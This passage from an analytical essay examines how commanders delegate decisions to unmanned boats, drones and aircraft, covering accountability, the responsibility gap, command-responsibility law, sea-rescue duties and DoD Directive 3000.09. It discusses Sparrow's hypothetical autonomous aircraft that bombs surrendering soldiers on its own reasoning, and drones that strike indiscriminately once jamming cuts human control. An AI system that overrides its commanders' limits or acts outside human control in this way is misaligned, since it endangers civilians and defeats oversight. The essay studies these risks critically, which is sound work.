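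Armed forces can sometimes avoid having to delegate by building a better link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable, so they have no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes heavy strike drones that crews can fly over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, inside the long-range drones it uses for precise strikes on Kyiv. A cable would not help a boat 20 miles offshore, but a relay drone overhead could. Some commanders have no link, and so have to delegate, because of an earlier decision not to buy one.

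### Orders that a machine can check

A commander who delegates in advance has to set limits on the area, the time and the permitted actions, and say when the vehicle must stop. An order to a rescue boat might read as follows:

*Search area A. Continue without a link for up to 90 minutes. Stop the engine within 20 metres of a person. Take anyone who boards to the transfer point. Do not leave area A. Turn back if an unidentified vessel comes within two miles.*

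If the transfer point is outside area A, a human helmsman would realise what the commander meant, but a boat that followed the order literally might pick up the survivors and then stop at the edge of the area with them on board.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School for catching such mistakes. First, staff write the order in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and how they relate, so that both people and software can read it. Second, a program checks whether the order is logically coherent. In the example, it could report that no boat can stay inside area A and also reach a point outside it. Third, staff run the order in a simulation, which might reveal a different fault, such as a boat that needs 80 minutes to reach the swimmers and turns back ten minutes later. The paper also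 proposes digital signatures and encryption, so that a vehicle can confirm that an order came from its commander and that nobody altered it on the way.

These checks can show that an order is consistent, but not that it is good. If the staff drew area A around the wrong patch of sea, the order would still pass all of them.

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, fighting off pirates, and responding to an enemy's electronic decoy. From these they derived four levels of qualification for unmanned systems, similar to those sailors earn. At the first level, a system may do lifesaving work close to its commander, and at the second it may do so far away. At the third it may also use lethal force over long periods, and at the fourth it may do so where an enemy is trying to deceive it. Even at the fourth level, a person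 must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force.

They conclude that commanders can keep control over long distances, even when an enemy interferes with communications. Their evidence comes from scenarios and simulation, and the missile maker Raytheon paid for the work, so the conclusion needs testing at sea. Combat rescue also doesn't fit their scale well. A rescue boat may be unarmed and still meet a decoy beacon, so it would need the fourth level's tests for deception while doing the second level's job.

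### Maritime patrol

Patrol usually leaves the most time for human decisions. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) imagines a Triton, a large unmanned patrol aircraft, watching an archipelago alongside a crewed intelligence aircraft. When hostile warships arrive unexpectedly and disperse, the Triton's software changes its sensor priorities without prior approval. The mission commander then reviews the change, considers whether more information is needed, and decides whether to escalate toward a strike.

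This division makes sense because a commander can redirect a camera pointed at the wrong ship after losing only a few minutes, but cannot undo a strike on the wrong ship. When the ships will be in the area all day, thinking for 30 seconds, or even 30 minutes, before a strike may do little harm.

Distance creates more trouble for patrol boats than speed does. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that one of the Navy's medium unmanned vessels was on its first deployment in October. According to *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight* (Altman, 2026), Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, considers it a large challenge to get such boats across an ocean and sustain them in combat. Ukraine, by contrast, has mostly used its boats in the Black Sea, where it has its own coast. A boat far from any port needs standing permission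 for routine but important actions, such as shutting down an overheating engine or going around a storm, and commanders can grant this freely. Boarding or firing on another vessel can wait for a link, because on patrol it is normally acceptable if the vessel gets away in the meantime.

### Unmanned aircraft flying with fighters

Air combat leaves less time. Two aircraft 30 km apart that fly toward each other, each at 300 metres per second, will meet in 50 seconds. In that time a pilot can approve one plan but not every turn.

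In another of Visser's scenarios, F-35 fighters attack air defences alongside Ghost Bats, unmanned jets designed to fly with crewed aircraft. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat's software recommends a different formation and new sensor tasks. The F-35 mission commander compares the recommendation with the mission's priorities and sets limits. The commander then lets the Ghost Bats make small manoeuvres by themselves, because these are too quick to approve one at a time. The commander keeps control over lethal force and the order of the attack, because the choice of what to attack affects every other aircraft in the force.

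The person in charge is also close by. A link between aircraft flying together is harder to cut than one to a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away, so headquarters can delegate to the pilot before anyone delegates to a machine. In Visser's scenario of a long-range strike, for example, two F-35s lose contact with their headquarters on the way to attack a hardened facility. The pilots decide whether to continue, abort or change the task, and the missiles' software refines the approach and the aim point after release.

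Visser concludes that a human should remain the ultimate decision-maker. The scenarios are hypothetical and assume this arrangement from the start, so they illustrate it without showing that it works better than another. Visser also cites Have Raider, a Lockheed Martin demonstration in which software planned and flew strike missions and reacted to changing threats. Software can therefore do some air combat tasks, so keeping the pilot in charge of them needs a justification other than software's inability to do them.

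### Ship and air defence

Air defence is the best case for letting a machine fire without human approval, but a commander can still keep the permission narrow. For example, an order could allow automatic fire only at objects approaching the ship at more than 600 metres per second, which is faster than any airliner flies. Many anti-ship missiles are also slower than that, so the rule would not cover them. Software could more easily confuse these slower missiles with an airliner, but they also give the crew some time to check. A missile at 300 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover 15 km. That is still not much time, since the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

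A commander should separate the decision to shoot at an incoming missile from the decision to shoot back at whoever seems to have launched it. Brutzman and colleagues' fourth mission shows why. An enemy makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, the defending force reacts immediately by launching a swarm of robots that attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. When the orders instead require a person to confirm the identification, the attack never happens. A short delay does little harm here because a ship sailing at 20 knots moves only about 300 metres in 30 seconds. The real attacker, if there is one, will still be within easy reach.

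Ukraine has automated much of its defence against drones. Visser cites Sky Sentinel, a system that finds and tracks attack drones by itself and calculates how to hit them. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report based partly on Business Insider's, the defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95% of drone interception. The operator designates the target and the system does the rest, so even at that level of automation a person still makes the decision that could bring down a friendly aircraft.

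That arrangement works while a person can designate targets as fast as they arrive. In a larger attack, a commander might designate a whole group at once, such as everything flying below a certain height along a corridor that friendly aircraft have left. The safety of such an order depends on whether the corridor is empty, which someone can check before the attack begins.

### Strike drones that lose their link

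In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds of an attack, when a drone is low and close to its target. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in 24 Канал's report that the operator finds and marks the target, and software then tracks it and steers the drone until impact, even if the link fails.

This limited delegation seems to have had a large effect. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that autonomous guidance over the final stretch raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a three- or four-fold improvement from the same research. The research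 draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military staff and manufacturers, who have some reason to be enthusiastic, but even if the true gain is half as large, Ukraine achieved it while people still chose the targets. The Decoder adds that none of the AI systems deployed at the time handled the whole process from identification to strike.

Russia appears to have delegated more. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe that AI had selected the final target. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous in its headline. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents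 first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which like Tu.no relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had first directed the drone toward a particular area. People therefore decided to attack and chose the area, even if the investigators are right that software chose the target.

An attack on Kyiv on 2 December involved even less human control at the end. The Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Ukraine was blocking both the satellite navigation and the radio control of Russia's Shahed attack drones over the city. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), he explains that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that these drones used a different algorithm and relied on their own guidance to attack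 essentially "anywhere". The 29 drones killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy.

Beskrestnov is an official of the country under attack, and he inferred the method partly from the pattern of damage. If he is right, the defenders' jamming took away the Russian operators' control without stopping the drones. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* points out that Ukraine needs imported missiles to shoot these drones down. A 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Russian jamming has likewise failed to keep up with Ukrainian drones that no longer need a link. Jamming gives both sides a reason to delegate more, and how far they go depends on how much they care about what an unsupervised drone hits. A commander who cared about the people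 of Kyiv could have ordered the drones to crash in an empty field if they lost their link.

### Does delegation in advance preserve command?

A defender of human command can argue that delegation does not reduce the commander's authority. On this view, the machine only carries out a decision that a person already made by setting the area, the time limit and the permitted actions.

This reply is convincing for the Ukrainian target lock. An operator sees a truck and marks it, and the drone hits it perhaps ten seconds later. A civilian could walk up to the truck in that time, but the operator's judgement is about as recent as it could be. The reply is much less convincing for a Shahed over Kyiv, because the person who launched it may have known nothing about the building it hit.

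The difference is how closely conditions at the moment of action match those the commander had in mind, and the match gets worse over time. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there is a 5% chance each hour of an event that would make the commander change the order. The probability that the order still fits is then 95% after one hour, 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% after six hours and 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29% after a day.

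Some orders stay valid longer because the target cannot move. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) describes a strike on one such target, an Iranian maintenance facility that three Corsairs hit in July. But even an order about a fixed building can go out of date if the building's use changes, as it did at Minab, where a school had once been part of a naval base.

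A vehicle that travels further can also meet more things its commander did not foresee. Unless its orders confine it to a fixed area, a boat that spends an hour at 35 knots without a link could be anywhere within about 3,800 square nautical miles, and after two hours within about 15,400. A time limit alone is therefore a weak safeguard for a fast vehicle.

The vehicle also cannot detect some changes. Its sensors may detect a patrol boat, which a stopping condition can cover, but not that a fishing boat has already picked up the swimmers or that two governments signed a ceasefire an hour ago. The software may also be less reliable in new conditions. In another essay in the Modern War Institute's collection, Jules Hurst warns that machine-learning programs identify things reliably only in conditions like those of their training. That is too sweeping for the best current models, but it was true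 of the compact person detector that found only 45% of people at new locations. A commander who delegates to such a detector has to foresee both what the enemy will do and where the detector will work.

One remedy is for the commander to choose whether a permission lapses unless someone renews it or stands unless someone cancels it. Jamming can block either message, so it ends the first kind of permission and prolongs the second. Permission to attack should usually lapse, because a drone that attacks after a ceasefire may kill people and restart a war, while one that gives up only misses a target. Permission for an unarmed rescue boat should usually stand, because a wasted trip is a much smaller loss than two abandoned swimmers.

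Ship defence looks better by this standard than its 17 seconds suggest. The captain can't approve each shot, but has a working link to the ship's own weapons. The captain can review every hour whether to allow automatic fire, and can switch it off when a friendly helicopter approaches. The relevant time is since the last review, not since the missile appeared. A captain who allows automatic fire at noon and doesn't think about it again is relying on a six-hour-old judgement at six o'clock. The Patriot commanders in 2003 had also delegated in advance, but they had done so for a different battle from the one they fought.

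### Which rescue decisions could a commander delegate?

Hurst proposes that software that identifies objects should run unsupervised only if the probable harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk through control measures.

A commander can easily justify delegating the launch of an unmanned boat, or of a hypothetical drone that takes off within three seconds of a wounded marine pressing a button. If the drone's flight takes five minutes, waiting 30 seconds for approval would leave the marine bleeding 10% longer, while a false alarm would waste one flight.

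Continuing after the link fails often passes the test too. Suppose the boat is ten miles from a reported raft, and again there is a 64% chance that two survivors are there. If they are, the boat has a 75% chance of saving each of them with an operator steering and, say, a 60% chance without one. Continuing without the operator then saves an average of 0.64 × 2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.77 people. If the boat turns back and another attempt two hours later has only a 30% chance of saving each survivor, returning saves an average of 0.38. So the software can be clearly worse than the operator and still be the better choice, because the operator is no longer available. The result would reverse if an unsupervised boat was likely to run the survivors over. Making it stop some distance away and letting them swim to it would reduce that risk, but would not help an unconscious pilot.

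Once someone has climbed aboard, the lost-link rule has to change, because holding position was merely wasteful when the boat was empty but now exposes survivors to the enemy. The boat should go to the transfer point, but others may still be in the water. Software can't easily tell whether they are alive, though the people on deck may know. A commander could give the senior survivor authority to send the boat off, perhaps with a switch and a code, which would still work if the link to headquarters were jammed. If eight people are in the water and the boat can't carry them all, the survivors on deck can also see who is worst hurt. They may be frightened, and they have a stake in the decision, but they have information that neither the software nor the commander can get.

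The decision to send a crewed helicopter fails Hurst's test, and there is little need to delegate it to software. At 70 metres per second, a helicopter takes about nine minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, so taking 30 seconds to decide adds roughly 6% to that time. If the link fails after take-off, the crew can decide whether to turn back. The decision to suspend a search is even less urgent.

Protective fire is much harder. During the F-15E rescue, Reapers struck people who came within three kilometres of the hidden officer. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 33 minutes to cover that distance, so a commander with a working link has time to look closely. If jamming then cuts the link, a drone with orders to fire at anyone within that radius might kill a shepherd, or friendly fighters like the Libyan rebels who were driving Captain Stark. One ordered to hold fire might do nothing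 while a patrol closes in, though it could still warn the officer by radio, if that link works, or fly out of the jamming to get help.

The commander could permit fire only in a narrow case, such as against an armoured vehicle of a type that only the enemy has. For people on foot, whom the software can't reliably tell apart, the safer order is to hold fire. A commander who gives that order accepts before take-off that the officer may be captured while an armed drone is overhead.

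## Does responsibility require a person with the power to decide?

If a patrol captures the hidden officer while an armed drone holds its fire overhead, his family will want to know why. The commander who gave the order can tell them, but the drone can't, although its log may record exactly what its software did. This difference is the basis for the fourth claim in the case for human command, which is that someone must answer for the result and that person needs the power to decide.

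The argument has three premises.

1. When a mission causes serious harm, someone should answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could have known about and controlled.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything.

So a person has to keep real control over any decision that could cause serious harm.

The second premise concerns blame, which is only one way of answering for a harm. A navy can compensate a dead pilot's family without finding that anyone did wrong. An engineer who had no say in the mission can explain why the software failed. If the family wanted only an explanation and money, nobody would need to have been in control. It is also unclear from the argument whether someone must be in control at the moment of the harm, or whether delegation in advance is enough.

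### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an unmanned aircraft with advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software detected the surrender and had a reason for killing the soldiers, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects them all.

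If the programmers warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it anyway takes on the responsibility. If the system learns from experience, it will make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, and long-range artillery offers a good analogy. An officer who fires it accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for any deaths they cause. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning applies to the weapons of 2007. He thinks it no longer applies once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the machine does but don't determine it.

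The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock up the aircraft or destroy it, but the victims' relatives would have no reason to see this as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people take seriously. If it could, sending it to war would be as grave as sending a soldier, and there would be little point in building it.

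The responsibility gap arises when machines are too independent for anyone else to answer for their choices but can't answer for those choices themselves. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who are too young to bear the blame for what they do but aren't fully under their commanders' control. An army that uses such machines is unfair to the people they kill if nobody answers for the deaths, but picking an officer to take the blame would be unfair to that officer. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that would make this normal.

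Human approval doesn't reassure him for long, because he expects faster weapons and vulnerable radio links to remove people from the decision. Even a pilot who approves every shot may be relying on an AI program that has already labelled the objects on the screen as friends or enemies.

### Does the commander already answer?

The artillery analogy is better than Sparrow allows. Suppose the aircraft attacked surrendering soldiers in one of every 50 trials. An officer who knows this and sends it against troops who are about to surrender is reckless. The machine's independence makes the decision worse, and we can blame the officer for taking the risk even though the officer didn't choose to bomb that column. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the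 coin for the result.

Now suppose the aircraft had passed 10,000 realistic trials without such an attack, and then made one on its first mission. Blaming the officer for the deaths seems unfair. But the attack begins to look like one of the accidents that Sparrow accepts. The main difference is that a human pilot who did the same thing would go on trial, and here there is nobody to try. How much this matters depends on the value of punishment. If soldiers would have committed 20 such crimes in the same number of missions, many of the people at risk might prefer the machine. Sparrow could reply that the number of lives saved does not settle what is just. *Just War and Robots' Killings* accepts that premise and still argues that robots may kill.

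Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be shared among the people in the chain of command. This suits rescue, where one officer may approve the mission, another choose the boats and a third set the search areas, so each can answer for a part. But each may then answer for so little that nobody has much reason to be careful.

A senior officer could also promise in advance to take the blame for whatever the machine does. Someone would then always be answerable, but the officer would have no more knowledge or control than before, and might be blamed for something they could not have prevented.

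Michael Robillard goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap. He criticises Sparrow's argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, and in a blog post, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This is surely right for a boat whose software steers around fishing vessels, but it is less obvious for current AI models, which make plans, give reasons and sometimes do things their developers did not expect.

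Part of this dispute is about responsibility in general. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think the participants often misunderstand each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility is. If responsibility is a fact about what a person knew and controlled, there can be a responsibility gap regardless of the regulations. If it comes from our practice of holding people responsible, a navy can close the gap by deciding beforehand who will be held responsible. The second view makes the problem easier to solve, but it doesn't explain why an officer should accept an unfair arrangement.

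### Command responsibility

International law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a subordinate breaks the law of war. The superior shares responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have told them, that the subordinate was committing the breach or was going to, and they failed to do what they feasibly could to prevent or repress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for military commanders with effective control of their forces. They are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent them, repress them or report them for investigation. The United States has joined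 neither treaty, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a comparable basis in 1945.

Suppose a captain's drone crew has twice fired at people without checking who they were. If the captain reads the reports and leaves the crew on duty, the captain meets both the knowledge and the power tests for liability. The captain may not have had the knowledge if someone hid the reports well enough, or the power if the crew belongs to another command. Judges take limits on power seriously. In 2018, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops remotely in another country.

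The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly, partly because it requires a crime by somebody else. Serious war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which courts do not attribute to software. If nobody has committed a crime, the commander has not failed to prevent one. The doctrine still covers the people who operate the machine. A commander who deliberately uses a machine to kill prisoners is guilty of killing them, just as if the weapon were a rifle.

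Commanders also learn about soldiers and software in different ways. They get to know their soldiers by living and training with them, and may hear how the soldiers talk about prisoners. The warning signs for software are mostly in test results, which a commander may not have seen or may not understand. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, cites Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol as the legal basis for holding commanders to account. It describes commanders who answer for targeting advice from AI that "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

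A commander can't punish an unmanned boat, and grounding one doesn't deter the others. But engineers can correct the same fault in every boat in the fleet by the next morning, which no court-martial can do for soldiers. Prevention may therefore be easier with machines.

A navy could still use the two tests in its own inquiries, asking whether the commander knew, or had reason to know, that the software fails in these conditions, and whether the commander could have changed it or taken it out of service. A commander who fails those tests may deserve to lose the command even if no court would convict.

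### The moral crumple zone

A human operator may also be blamed for an accident that was largely outside their control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning came back on. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots made mistakes, and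 American journalists concentrated on them. They wrote less about Airbus, which knew that these sensors iced up and had begun replacing them but had not reached this plane.

Elish attributes this partly to how American regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

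In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but she was also in a "moral crumple zone", the position of a person who takes the blame for failures in a system they only partly control.

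Elish mostly studies public perceptions of blame rather than court judgments, and she chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so her examples don't show how often operators are blamed in this way. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault. By the time most people heard about the overdoses, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident makes headlines at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to stop it.

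Adding a person can make accountability worse, which is a problem for the accountability argument. Suppose a force puts a sergeant at a console with ten seconds to approve each of a boat's proposed turns. The sergeant sees a green arrow and a button. When a turn takes the boat over a swimmer, the log shows that the sergeant pressed the button, and investigators can stop there. Nobody questions the officer who chose the ten-second limit or the designer who left the camera picture off the display, so the next sergeant gets the same console. Without the sergeant, investigators would have had to start with the officer and the designer.

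The Defense Science Board's warning about gaps between responsibility and authority, which Murphy presented, applies here. The force can close the gap by giving the sergeant the picture and enough time to use it, or by not holding the sergeant responsible for the turns.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define it precisely enough for engineers to use. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, and propose two necessary conditions.

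Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, even when circumstances change. One program seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a rescue program that has learned to look for orange life vests will do well until it has to find a pilot who has lost his.

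The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must have been able to understand what the system might do, and to see that others could reasonably blame them for it. Philosophers often explain tracing with a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Operators have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

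Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A boat that has lost its link can satisfy both if it reliably stops for people in the water and the commander who sent it understood how it would behave. The sergeant's boat may satisfy neither, because its behavior does not track the reason for avoiding swimmers, and the sergeant, the obvious person to trace the accident to, understood very little about how the boat would behave.

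The conditions are also weaker than they sound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons the system should track, and they accept that a system under meaningful control can serve bad ends. They also don't specify how much reliability is enough.

### Duties to rescue people at sea

In a rescue, people can also be to blame for what they failed to do. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay after each engagement, to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Aircrew who come down in the sea count as shipwrecked. The Convention protects enemies as well as friends, so a program that looked only for friendly beacons would not meet this duty if enemy sailors were in the same water.

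What is possible depends on the equipment available. A commander with only crewed ships can often say that a search near enemy missiles was too dangerous. A commander who also had an unmanned boat available would find this harder to say. Buying unmanned boats may therefore increase what the law requires of the commanders who have them.

Civilian shipmasters have a separate duty to rescue people at sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to make the masters of their ships help people in danger of being lost, if they can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a master who learns that people are in distress must go to them at full speed. A master who decides not to go must record the reason in the log. The exception for danger to crew or passengers would hardly apply to a ship with nobody aboard.

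The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the non-mandatory code took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032. The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to the Corsair off Oman.

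Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, even when software is navigating. The master may be ashore but should have the means to intervene, and only one master should be responsible at any moment. Whoever takes over should first get enough time and information to understand the situation. If shipping companies follow this, it should prevent the kind of handover that Elish criticises. Auditors should also be able to trace software to the organisations responsible for it, and investigators should be able to reconstruct automated decisions from logs.

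Under the code's short chapter on search and rescue, the master keeps the duty to assist people in distress. Each ship should have its own plan for helping them, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place for survivors, who should be able to talk to the remote operations centre. Elsewhere, however, the code requires the master to be physically on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would include survivors, so a master ashore would have to travel to the ship as soon as it had picked someone up, which is presumably not the intention.

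A more serious weakness is that the rescue chapter sets no standard for detecting people in the water. The code's rules on situational awareness concern the information needed for safe navigation, and a swimmer doesn't endanger a cargo ship. But a master's duty to help begins with finding people or hearing about them, so if a company installs a poor detector, its ships will have to stop for fewer people.

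### The survivor the software dismissed

Suppose four unmanned naval boats search for aircrew on a 12-hour winter night after a battle (the numbers here are invented). At two in the morning, one boat's thermal camera picks up a pilot 150 metres away. The software scores the contact at 0.31 and reports only contacts above 0.40, so the boat carries on, and the pilot dies before dawn. An operator ashore could have taken over the boat at any moment, but had no reason to because the contact never appeared on the screen.

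Blaming the operator would be a clear case of the moral crumple zone. It would not be one if the display had shown the contact and the operator had dismissed it without examining it.

The commander had chosen the threshold. In night trials with a threshold of 0.25, the boats found 80 of 100 volunteers in the water, but each boat raised 20 false alarms per hour of searching. A boat took three minutes to check each alarm, so it spent as long checking as searching. With a threshold of 0.40, the boats found only 65 of the 100 but raised four false alarms per hour, which took 12 minutes to check. Over a 12-hour night, each boat therefore gets 6 hours of searching at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one. Multiplying the hours by the share of people found gives

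threshold 0.25: 6 × 0.80 = 4.8

threshold 0.40: 10 × 0.65 = 6.5

Rescuers should find about a third more people per night with the higher threshold. It was the better choice, even though the system would have flagged this pilot at the lower one. The commander owes the family that explanation, and probably owed it to the aircrews before they flew. Punishing the commander for the choice would be unfair.

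The commander may be to blame for a different failure, never asking what happened to the contacts the boats discarded. The boats could have sent the operator a picture of each contact that scored between 0.25 and 0.40 while they kept searching. Each of the four boats would have sent about 16 extra pictures per hour of searching, and checking all 64 at 15 seconds each would have taken 16 minutes of the operator's hour. If the commander never asked about the discarded contacts, that is a real failure and more useful to investigate than the operator's.

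Some of the blame could belong to the manufacturer. If its engineers ran the trials in calm water but told the navy that the results would hold in rough water, the commander chose the threshold using bad information. If they stated the limits clearly, the commander accepted those limits when choosing the threshold.

None of this looks like a war crime, and a sensible threshold is compatible with the duty to take all possible measures to search. But a commander would breach that duty by sending the boats only to be able to report a search, knowing that the cameras were useless in the dark.

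The commander's position changes the next day, when someone reads the log and finds that a boat passed the pilot. If another boat passes another survivor a week later, and nobody has reconsidered the settings, the commander can no longer claim not to have known. But if the boats save only the contacts they report, nobody will ever find out that one of them passed the pilot, and nobody will have to answer for it. Under IMO's code, a merchant ship should store its records for at least 30 days, so they may be gone if a family starts asking questions in the sixth week.

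In this case, the accountability argument is right that the person who answers for a mistake needs power, but wrong that they must use it at the moment of the mistake. Approving every contact on the screen would have made no difference, because this one never appeared there. The commander needed authority over the threshold, the trials and the decision to use the boats at all. If the manufacturer had locked the threshold and headquarters had ordered the boats to sea, the commander would have been in the crumple zone too, at a higher rank. If a navy wants its commanders to answer for the pilot, it has to let them change the threshold or keep the boats in port.

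## What do current rules require of commanders?

A commander who is accountable for an unmanned system needs authority over its settings and the decision to use it. Military rules on autonomy could guarantee that authority, but the main American rule, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons in some detail and leaves out unarmed rescue boats. The directive is also due for a rewrite, which President Trump ordered in June 2026.

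### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a rule about design. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and an officer could still fail to use the judgement that a weapon allows. A separate rule on conduct requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

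The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian drones that lock on to a truck after an operator marks it would be semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates it. It is "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

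A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it attacks ten tanks that an operator picked out on a screen, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, even though a person chose the model.

All these weapons have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and tries countermeasures. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request more input. Operators need a display they can readily understand and a clear way to switch functions off. The armed services also have to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, a need illustrated by the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003.

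The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, so the tests do not have to show that a weapon never errs. The directive gives no number for these levels, which leaves someone to decide what is acceptable.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The official responsible for research joins them for the first, and the official responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, whether the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets requires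 a new review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision that Congress has since passed on notification of these waivers.

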